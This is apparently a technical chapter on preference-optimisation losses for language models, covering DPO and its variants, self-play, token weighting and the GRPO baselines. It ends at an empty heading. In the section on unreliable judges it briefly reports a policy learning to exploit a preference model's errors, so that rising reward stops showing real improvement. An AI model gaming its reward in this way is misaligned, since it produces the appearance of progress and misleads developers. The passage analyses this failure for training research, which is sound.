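### The preferred response and the gap

A larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses usually comes with a better preferred response, so it is hard to tell whether the gap or the better response helps. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers. In every run, they trained the Tülu 3 8B supervised model with DPO.

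| Preferred / rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

On UltraFeedback prompts, lowering the quality of the preferred response reduced AlpacaEval 2 scores by up to eleven points, while raising the quality of the rejected response reduced them by at most three. In further runs on these prompts, better preferred responses added seven to nine points when the quality gap between the two responses was held roughly constant. Roughly doubling or tripling the gap while keeping the preferred responses the same added about one point.

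*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) seems to contradict this, proposing that a consistent difference in quality within each pair can improve a policy even when both responses are weak. In its main recipe, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every preferred response and a 1.5B model from the same family wrote every rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved the Tülu 3 8B supervised model by 0.4 points more on average than DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data, which included responses from much stronger models. When Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote the preferred responses, the policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, although Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is worse at GSM8K than the policy being trained.

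A formula in Pan and colleagues' own paper shows how a policy can surpass its preferred responses. Suppose the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a response more likely relative to others when it has a higher ratio of probability under the preferred source to probability under the rejected source. The quality of the preferred source matters only through this ratio. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference model is right 60% of the time. If the preferred source is right 50% of the time and the rejected source 40%, the optimal model with $\beta = 1$ is right 69% of the time, more often than either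 source or the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is right 99% of the time. But if the rejected responses come from the reference model itself, training with the same preferred responses lowers accuracy to 50% with $\beta = 1$ and to 3% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. But their example assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the rejected responses come from the reference model, which makes $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ equal to $\pi_w$. If the rejected responses come from a weaker source, the formula does not imply this limit.

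The experimental results also conflict less than the two conclusions do. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better preferred responses helped mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers and style affects the result. On GSM8K, the seven pairings differed by at most 2.2 points. An average over many tests of knowledge and skill, like the one in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, would show much less of this effect.

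Olmo 3 used delta learning for its reasoning model, with preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone made the model worse, whereas DPO on the pairs improved it. The approach needs no judge, because each response is labeled according to which model wrote it. However, the difference between the two models must match what the developer wants to teach. If the larger model also writes longer answers or uses more headings, the policy will learn those habits too.

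### Opponents in self-play

The methods so far assume that each response has a fixed reward, at least in the judge's estimate. This assumption fails if preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. Which response is most likely to win then depends on the policy it competes against. Against a policy that writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A is the most likely to win, at 71%. Once the policy mostly writes A, C is the most likely to win.

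Nash methods look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy writes A, B and C equally often. These methods replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Each update needs one response from the policy and one from an opponent, so sampling also involves choosing an opponent.

In Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model:

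$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the policy plays against itself, and with $\alpha = 1$, it plays against the reference model. Values in between keep the opponent from cycling along with the policy. Normalising over all possible responses would be impossible, so the implementation approximates the mixture by combining the two models' probabilities one token at a time. This requires running both models to generate each of the opponent's responses.

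Direct Nash optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, works in rounds like iterative DPO. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's score is its estimated chance of beating the policy's other responses. DNO then trains on pairs with clearly different scores, using a DPO-like loss. The practical version also adds a response from GPT-4 Turbo to the candidates, so that they include text the policy would not have generated. Some of these methods make the same update as an online pairwise loss when the opponent is chosen suitably.

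Outdated responses cause an additional problem in self-play. With a fixed reward, an old response keeps its score even if the policy no longer generates it. In self-play, a new response's score depends on the responses it is compared with, so if those are outdated, the policy can keep learning to beat an earlier version of itself.

### Near-identical pairs, stale responses and unreliable judges

If two responses are nearly the same, the label may be arbitrary. Djuhera and colleagues suggest this as one reason a reward model disagreed with so many labels in public datasets. Identical text at the start of both responses contributes nothing to the DPO update, because the positive and negative weights on those tokens cancel. The update then depends on the text from the first difference onward, which may differ only in wording.

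Requiring a minimum gap in reward removes many of these pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response only 55% of the time. The threshold has to suit the reward model, since reward models use different scales. A threshold also removes prompts whose responses all have similar rewards, so developers should check which kinds of prompts disappear.

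A developer can easily detect stale responses by occasionally sampling from the current policy. If the new responses regularly score higher than the stored preferred ones, training on the stored pairs teaches the policy to imitate text worse than its own. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Shunyu Liu et al., 2025) describes fDPO, a method that drops a pair when the policy's new response scores higher than the preferred one. The delta learning results suggest that such pairs can still be useful if the rejected response is even worse in the same respects, so this filter may discard good data. A small comparison run with and without the filter would show whether it helps on a given dataset.

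Fresh responses bring the opposite problem, because the judge has to score text unlike the text it learned from. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model agreed less and less with the golden model as the policy moved away from the original data. The preference model was still more accurate than the policies used as classifiers, but the policy was learning to exploit its growing errors, so a rising reward on new samples is weak evidence that the policy is improving.

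The remedy is to retrain the judge on new labels for the policy's recent responses. In their iterative version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues retrain the reward model on samples from the current policy and mix in 10% of the older data to prevent forgetting. Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive, but even a few hundred comparisons per round can show whether the judge's preferences still match theirs.

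## Weighting the gradient of a preference pair

The loss function determines how strongly each update pushes the two responses in a pair apart. In DPO, the preferred response gets the weight $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ and the rejected one gets $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Most of DPO's successors change these two weights, and their updates are often more similar than their loss functions look.

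### One direction, several weights

Let $\rho$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses:

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin is then $m = \beta\rho$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of losses (GPO), each of which is the average of $f(\beta\rho)$ for some convex function $f$. Picking the better of two responses is a binary classification problem, so any standard binary classification loss can also be used as a preference loss. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

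The reference model is fixed, so the chain rule gives the same expression for the whole family:

$$-\nabla_\theta f(\beta\rho) = -\beta f'(\beta\rho)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Because $f$ does not appear inside the brackets, the gradients of all losses in the family lie along the same line for a single pair and differ only in the coefficient in front. Since $f$ is convex, this coefficient never increases as $\rho$ increases. GPO also requires $f'(0) < 0$, so the coefficient is positive at the start of training. Across a batch, however, the losses weight the pairs differently, so the combined updates can still point in different directions.

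The losses also imply different rewards. Tang and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with the same $f$ and then solving the KL-penalised objective exactly. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers the true reward, up to a constant. The squared loss recovers a response's average chance of beating another response from the dataset.

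### A worked comparison

The next table shows the pair weight at four values of $\rho$, divided by its value at $\rho = 0$, with $\beta = 0.1$. For IPO, the table uses the original loss, which *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives as $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. With $\tau = 0.1$, this loss is smallest at $\rho = 5$. Tang and colleagues write the loss as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, which is smallest at $\rho = 10$.

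| Loss | Pair weight | $\rho = -15$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 3$ | $\rho = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ | 1.64 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| IPO (squared) | $2\,(5 - \rho)$ | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\beta$ while $\beta\rho < 1$, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | $\beta\, e^{-\beta\rho}$ | 4.48 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Savage | $2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)^2\,\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | 0.98 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

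A $\rho$ of 15 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about three million. Small changes per token can produce this value, because $\rho$ adds up changes over whole responses. If each response has 150 tokens, $\rho$ reaches 15 when the log-probability of each token rises by an average of 0.05 in the preferred response and falls by an average of 0.05 in the rejected one.

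When $\rho$ is already this large, DPO still pushes the two responses apart at about a third of its initial strength, and it would continue to do so at any finite gap. The hinge loss gives the pair zero gradient. IPO reverses the update, lowering the preferred response's log-probability and raising the rejected one's until $\rho$ falls back to 5.

The column for $\rho = -15$ matters for mislabelled pairs, because a policy that ranks such a pair correctly appears badly wrong when judged by the label. DPO's weight cannot exceed twice its initial value, whereas the weights of IPO and the exponential loss grow without limit, so a few bad labels could dominate an update under those two losses. The Savage loss gives less weight to pairs that the policy appears to rank very wrongly, which helps explain its reputation for tolerating outliers. Tang and colleagues list it among their convex losses,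 but it is not convex for such pairs.

Before the division, the weights at $\rho = 0$ are 0.05 for DPO, 0.1 for the hinge loss and 10 for IPO. Optimisers that rescale the gradient remove much of this difference, but a learning rate tuned for one loss may still be wrong for another.

### Why the losses start out alike

A Taylor expansion around $\rho = 0$ shows how similar the losses are while the policy is close to the reference model:

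$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The second term widens the gap between the responses and differs between losses only in its scale, $f'(0)\beta$. The third term regularises the policy and is smallest at $\rho = 0$, where the policy and the reference model have the same difference in log-probability between the two responses. The relative weight is therefore about $1 - c\rho$, with $c = \beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$.

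The constant $c$ makes the settings of different losses comparable. It is $\beta/2$ for DPO and $2\tau$ for the original IPO, so near the start IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ restrains the policy four times as strongly as DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. IPO would need $\tau = 0.025$ to match DPO there, which puts its target at 20. An experiment that sets both $\beta$ and $\tau$ to 0.1 therefore partly compares two strengths of regularisation. For the hinge loss, $c$ is zero because the restraint begins abruptly at $\rho = 1/\beta$, which the expansion does not capture.

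Tang and colleagues tested this by training summarisation models with six losses and a range of $\beta$ values. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at about $\beta = 1$, and most of the others did best at about 10. Once $\beta$ was tuned, the losses reached similar quality at a similar KL divergence.

The regularisation in these losses is weaker than the KL penalty it replaces. The gradient of the KL penalty also pulls squared log-ratio differences towards zero, but it does so on responses sampled from the current policy, whereas the losses act only on the stored pairs. In the summarisation runs, the two quantities moved together when $\beta$ was large and diverged when it was small. The losses also depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If both responses become far less likely by the same factor, neither $\rho$ nor the regularisation changes, so likelihood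 displacement can still occur.

### Labels that never disagree

IPO's reversal looks perverse, but it prevents the policy from becoming certain when the labels are deterministic. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share $q$ of them, more than half, prefer $y_w$. Training on all their labels stops at the gap where the opposing pushes cancel:

- DPO stops at $\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.
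- IPO stops at $\rho = \frac{2q-1}{2\tau}$.
- The hinge loss stops at $\rho = 1/\beta$, whatever $q$ is.

With $\beta = \tau = 0.1$ and 80% agreement, the gap is 13.9 for DPO, 3 for IPO and 10 for the hinge loss. With full agreement, IPO's gap grows only to 5 and the hinge loss's stays at 10, but DPO's has no limit. Only dissenting labels keep DPO's gap finite, so it also has no limit for a pair with a single label.

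Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example from the original IPO paper. The policy chooses among three responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. In the data, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$. DPO drives the probability of $y_1$ towards 1 for any $\beta$. IPO with a target of 5 converges to a $\rho$ of 3.33 for the first two pairs and 6.67 for the third, which gives the three responses probabilities of 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1%. The third pair has overshot its target, so its weight is negative, and its downward push on $y_1$ exactly cancels the upward push from the first pair. Raising $\tau$ to 1 gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%, so the regularisation setting controls the outcome, as intended.

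DPO behaves reasonably well in practice, which Tang and colleagues attribute to real preferences almost never being unanimous. But most pairs in a dataset have only one label, so their recorded preferences are unanimous. The more likely reason is that developers stop training long before the gaps become extreme.

Unlike the hinge loss in the table, the published SLiC loss, as Meng and colleagues give it, has no reference model and includes a supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The preferred response therefore keeps a weight of $\lambda$ after the hinge term reaches zero, and its probability continues to rise.

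### Changing how large the weight is

Many variants keep DPO's direction and its logistic function but change which pairs get the largest weights. R-DPO does this to discourage long responses. With $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the lengths of the two responses in tokens, its pair weight is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-m - \alpha\,(n_w - n_l)\big)$$

A pair whose preferred response is longer gets a smaller weight, since its label may reflect length more than quality. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a difference of 20 tokens, the factor $\sigma$ at the first step is 0.27 if the longer response is preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one is. With a difference of 100 tokens, the factors are 0.007 and 0.993, so even a small $\alpha$ can nearly remove many pairs from the data. The two responses in a pair still have equal and opposite weights.

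SimPO has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, so its counterpart of the margin is

$$m_S = \frac{\beta}{n_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and its weights are

$$w(y_w) = +\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma(\gamma - m_S), \qquad w(y_l) = -\frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - m_S)$$

where $\gamma$ is the minimum lead that the loss asks for. Meng and colleagues wanted the training signal to match the way a model generates text, which involves no reference model. After DPO, only about half of their training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the preferred response.

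DPO starts with every margin at 0 and so weights all pairs equally in the first update, while SimPO, which has no reference model, already weights them differently. Suppose $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, and the two responses have average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0 per token. SimPO's factor $\sigma$ is then 0.65 if the more likely response is the preferred one and 0.80 if it is the rejected one.

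SimPO also gives more weight to each token of the shorter response. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, each preferred token gets four times the weight of each rejected token. DPO weights all the tokens equally, so the longer response can dominate the update. When both responses start with the same text, the two weights on that text cancel in DPO, but in SimPO they leave a remainder proportional to $1/n_w - 1/n_l$. Training with SimPO therefore makes a shared opening more likely when the preferred response is shorter and less likely when it is longer.

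DPO and SimPO look more alike once we move the reference model into the lead, as Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, do. DPO's weight is then $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma_i - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$, with a separate lead for each pair:

$$\gamma_i = \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

DPO thus sets a large target lead where the reference model already ranks the preferred response higher, and a negative one where it ranks the rejected response higher. Deng and colleagues consider this backwards, since the pairs that most need correcting may get too little weight. SimPO's constant lead avoids that problem but still gives weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly. AMaPO keeps SimPO's length normalisation and sets the lead from the policy's current ranking, with a large lead for misranked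 pairs and none for correctly ranked ones. It improved ranking accuracy and benchmark results in Deng and colleagues' tests. AMaPO assumes that misranked pairs should get more weight, but Gao and colleagues found that the most difficult pairs made DPO worse. AMaPO is therefore safest on data with reliable labels and pairs that are not too difficult for the model.

### Changing the sign with a reward gap

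Preference labels do not record how much better one response is than the other. DPO therefore widens the gap between them even when the rejected response is nearly as good, and the policy needlessly "unlearns" good text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives this as the reason for reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). NVIDIA had reward-model scores for most of its synthetic data and finished training Nemotron-4 340B Instruct with three rounds of RPO.

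RPO makes the margin match the difference in reward instead of growing for as long as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, later turned it into a general framework with a choice of distance between the two quantities. For the KL-based distance, their gradient gives a pair weight of

$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r) - \sigma(m)\big]$$

where $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's score minus that of the rejected one, and $\eta$ sets the scale. The weight is zero when $m = \eta\,\Delta r$ and negative beyond that point.

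In RPO, the reward gap affects both the initial gradient weight and the value of $\rho$ at which training on the pair should end. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 3 gives an initial weight of $0.45\beta$, close to DPO's $0.5\beta$, and a target of $\rho = 30$. A gap of 0.2 gives an initial weight of only $0.05\beta$ and a target of $\rho = 2$, so RPO lowers $\rho$ if it reaches 3.

Several other losses are special cases. An infinite reward gap gives DPO, and a squared distance with the same target for every pair gives IPO. Replacing $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$ with a constant gives cDPO. A constant of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a 10% label error rate, and the gradient is then zero at $m \approx 2.2$.

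RPO depends on accurate scores. A reward model that overrates long answers would mislabel some pairs under DPO, but under RPO it would also set the wrong target for pairs it labels correctly. The choice of the scale $\eta$ also matters, because a clear difference in quality may be a score gap of 0.5 in one reward model trained on comparisons and 5 in another.

### Changing the balance between the two responses

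DPO can reach a large margin while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. DPOP, proposed by Pal and colleagues, adds a push on the preferred response, calibrated against the reference model. Its weights have the form

$$w(y_w) = s + b, \qquad w(y_l) = -s$$

where $s$ is the usual pair weight and $b$ is a positive amount that applies when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Meng and colleagues explain why this matters in mathematics, where a pair may differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". They suggest that the lack of such a push may be one reason why most preference losses lowered accuracy on GSM8K in at least one of their four settings.

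Cal-DPO, by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, gives each response its own target. Writing $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two log-ratios, it adds the squared terms $(a_w - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ and $(a_l + \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ to a DPO loss without the factor $\beta$. The weights become

$$w(y_w) = \sigma(a_l - a_w) + 2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta} - a_w\Big), \qquad w(y_l) = -\sigma(a_l - a_w) - 2\Big(a_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)$$

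With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are +5 and −5. Suppose both responses have become much less likely, with $a_w = -5$ and $a_l = -15$. The gap is still 10, and DPO would continue to lower the probability of the rejected response. Cal-DPO gives both responses a weight of about +20, so it raises both probabilities. It can do this because its loss depends on each log-ratio separately, whereas a loss that depends only on $\rho$ must give the two responses equal and opposite weights.

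KTO removes the pairing altogether. It needs only individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable, which are easier to collect from a deployed product than comparisons. Let $h$ be a response's implicit reward and $z$ a baseline equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. With $z$ held fixed, the weights are

$$w = +\lambda_w\,\beta\,\sigma(h - z)\,\sigma(z - h) \quad \text{or} \quad w = -\lambda_l\,\beta\,\sigma(h - z)\,\sigma(z - h)$$

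for desirable and undesirable responses respectively. Meng and colleagues print the part of the loss for rejected responses with the opposite sign, which would make training raise their probability.

KTO's weight is largest when $h = z$ and shrinks on both sides. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = 0$, it falls to 60% of its maximum at log-ratios of ±15 and to 3% at ±50. A desirable response that has become very unlikely under the policy therefore gets little weight, whereas DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs that its implicit reward misranks by the widest margin. This makes KTO less sensitive to bad labels but slower to correct serious errors. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the balance between desirable and undesirable responses, which is useful when one kind is far more common.

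### Weights based on quality and difficulty

*Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) combines several of these changes. It multiplies each pair's loss by two factors, one for the quality of the pair and one for how well the policy has already learned it. The quality factor is $\sigma(\eta\,(S_w - S_l))$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are scores from people, a strong language model or a reward model. This factor is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a very large difference, so it can at most double the weight of one correctly labelled pair relative to another. It therefore gives ambiguous pairs less weight but does not remove them, although the paper describes it as filtering them out.

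The performance factor comes from the focal loss, which computer-vision researchers developed so that easy examples would not dominate training. In its basic form, it multiplies DPO's loss by $\sigma(-m)^k$. Because this factor also depends on the policy, the gradient has an extra term, and the pair weight (before the quality factor) is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)^k\,\big[\sigma(-m) - k\,\sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

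With $k = 3$, the value Uni-DPO uses, the relative weights at $\rho = -15$, 0, 3 and 15 are 4.97, 1, 0.55 and 0.02, compared with 1.64, 1, 0.85 and 0.36 for DPO. This basic form made training unstable, so the final version uses length-normalised log-probabilities and replaces the reference model with a constant margin, much as SimPO does. Uni-DPO also adds a weight of $\lambda/n_w$ to the preferred response if it scores highly and has become less likely than under the reference model.

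The factors change the size of the weight but never its sign, which is the main difference from RPO. The added term changes the balance.

Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 models with Uni-DPO and compared the results mainly with DPO and SimPO. On Arena-Hard, Gemma 2 9B reached 67.1% with Uni-DPO and 59.1% with SimPO. However, Llama 3 8B Base scored slightly lower on IFEval's strict accuracy measure with Uni-DPO than with DPO or SimPO. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

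| Training method | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| SimPO | 19.4 | 44.7 |
| Uni-DPO | 23.8 | 47.2 |
| Without the quality factor | 19.7 | 44.7 |
| Without the performance factor | 22.1 | 44.2 |
| Without length normalisation | 5.2 | 47.0 |
| Without the extra push | 22.4 | 46.2 |

Each of the two factors added about two to four points. For the base model, length normalisation mattered far more than either factor, and without it the model did no better than before preference training. The quality factor uses scores that DPO and SimPO don't use, so part of the gain may come from this extra information. A comparison with RPO, which uses the same kind of scores, would show whether the scores work better as a multiplier than as a target.

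The Uni-DPO paper reports average gains in mathematics over the untrained models of 8.3 points at 1.5B and 17.7 points at 7B, and concludes that the method's advantage grows with size. Uni-DPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on the smaller model and 5.3 on the larger one, and SimPO by 3.9 and 3.1. Its advantage over other preference methods therefore shrank as the model grew, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

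### Weights for individual tokens

All the methods above give every token in a response the same weight. If a rejected answer contains ten correct steps and one wrong one, DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps as well as the wrong one.

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extends SimPO by training only on tokens to which the policy assigns a probability below the average for their response. The selected tokens in the preferred response get the weight $\frac{\beta}{k_w}\sigma(\gamma - m_S)$, where $k_w$ is the number selected and $m_S$ covers only selected tokens. Unselected tokens get zero weight. The rule adds almost no computation, because training already computes these probabilities. In the number 22, for example, it may select the first digit, where several digits were plausible, and skip the second, which was easy to predict. ConfPO outperformed methods that train on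 all tokens on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But a low-probability token is not necessarily a bad one, and an unusual but correct step in a rejected proof would still receive the full penalty.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead estimate whether penalising a token would harm the preferred response. Their method, GAW-PO, compares the token's log-probability gradient with two others, that of the preferred response in the same pair and the average over all preferred responses in the dataset. The score $s_t$ is the larger of the two dot products. If it is high, lowering the token's probability would undo part of what the preferred responses teach, so the token gets a smaller penalty:

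$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Each token of the preferred response has the weight $+\beta\,\sigma(-m')$, and token $t$ of the rejected response has the weight $-\beta\,w_t\,\sigma(-m')$. Here $m'$ is the margin computed with each rejected token's log-ratio multiplied by $w_t$.

Calculating full gradients for every token would take far too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues measure them in a small adapter attached to the starting model. They use the adapter only for this calculation and keep the resulting weights fixed throughout training. The calculation took 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, about one and a half times as long as a training run.

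The formula changes the balance as well as the tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights between 0 and 1, but the fraction lies between −1 and 1, so $w_t$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token loses at least a quarter of its penalty, and the average weight was 0.489. If all the weights were exactly one half, the update would be

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m')\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

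This weighting is half supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response and half DPO. The gradients from any opening text that both responses share no longer cancel, so training makes that text more likely.

They trained the 7B Olmo 3 supervised model and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO, an earlier token-weighting method and the best baseline. It came first on eight benchmarks. However, GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of DPO and TIS-DPO, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the token weights.

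A second experiment used the same learning rate for DPO and GAW-PO and varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002. The two methods behaved similarly at the larger values. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated at smaller values, losing nearly all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO improved as $\beta$ fell and averaged 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO's average at any setting.

Two control runs at $\beta = 0.002$ separate the effects of balance and token choice. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average of 45.73, and random weights between 0 and 1 produced 44.46. Halving the penalty therefore prevented most of the collapse without any information about individual tokens. Choosing the tokens by gradient added another 2.1 points, more than half of which came from the programming benchmark HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.4 to 75.4. It made almost no difference in mathematics.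 A developer whose DPO runs collapse at low $\beta$ could try the uniform weight first, since it needs no gradient calculation to weight the tokens. The tests did not include open-ended chat, where the tokens that make an answer worse are harder to locate than an error in a program.

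## Weighting the gradient of scored responses

A preference pair records only which response is better, but a reward model, an AI judge or an answer checker can give each response a score. Methods such as PPO and GRPO turn that score into a gradient weight. They subtract a baseline and may also rescale the result, correct for outdated samples, divide by length and add a KL penalty.

### Why subtract a baseline

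REINFORCE weights each response's log-probability gradient by its reward. This gives the right update on average, but single samples can be far off. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses, one correct and one wrong, and a single parameter that favours the correct one. The log-probability gradients are then +0.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for the wrong one. With rewards of 11 and 10, the update is +5.5 half the time and −5 the other half. The average update is 0.25, but it takes over 400 samples to reduce the standard error to that size. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards changes the weights to +0.5 and −0.5, so every sample gives an update of exactly 0.25.

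The average stays at 0.25 because a baseline that does not depend on the response cancels out, as in the earlier REINFORCE derivation. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that the least noisy baseline is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, if the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward. This expected reward, which is not known exactly, is called the value of the prompt.

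### PPO's value model

PPO trains a value model to estimate the expected reward for the prompt and each partial response, so each token can have its own weight. Suppose a solution has three steps and ends with a reward of 1. The value model estimates the chance of success as 0.25 at the start, 0.25 after the first step and 0.80 after the second. Subtracting the value before each step from the final reward gives weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.20. Using the change in value during each step instead gives 0, 0.55 and 0.20, so the second step gets most of the weight. PPO implementations usually blend these two methods.

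The choice of weight matters when the value model is wrong. Weighting by the final reward minus a poor value estimate still gives the correct gradient on average, because the estimate depends only on the text before the step. Weighting by the change in value is less noisy, but it carries the value model's errors into the update.

The value model also takes memory and computation. Group-based methods avoid this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using their rewards to estimate the prompt's value. Every token in a response then has the same weight, because this baseline estimates the value of the prompt and not of the unfinished response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) attributes the equal weights to having a reward only at the end, but PPO can give tokens different weights even when the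 reward comes only at the end.

### A group of four

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) weights each response by its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group instead, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", subtracts the same average as GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the weights for two groups of four responses, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

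| Method | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0: correct | Wrong | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | −1 |

In the first group, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO's weight for the correct answer is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Each of the three group-based methods gives the correct answer three times the weight of a wrong one, with the opposite sign, so their weights are proportional. If training used only this prompt, changing the learning rate would make the methods identical.

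In the second group, Dr. GRPO's weights are again 0.75 times RLOO's. The factor is always $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, because Dr. GRPO includes a response's own reward in the average. The learning rate can absorb this factor, since the factor is the same for every prompt. GRPO's weights are 1.73 times RLOO's in the first group but only 1.5 times in the second. In a batch containing both prompts, GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to the prompt with one correct answer, and changing the learning rate cannot offset this.

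### The standard-deviation identity

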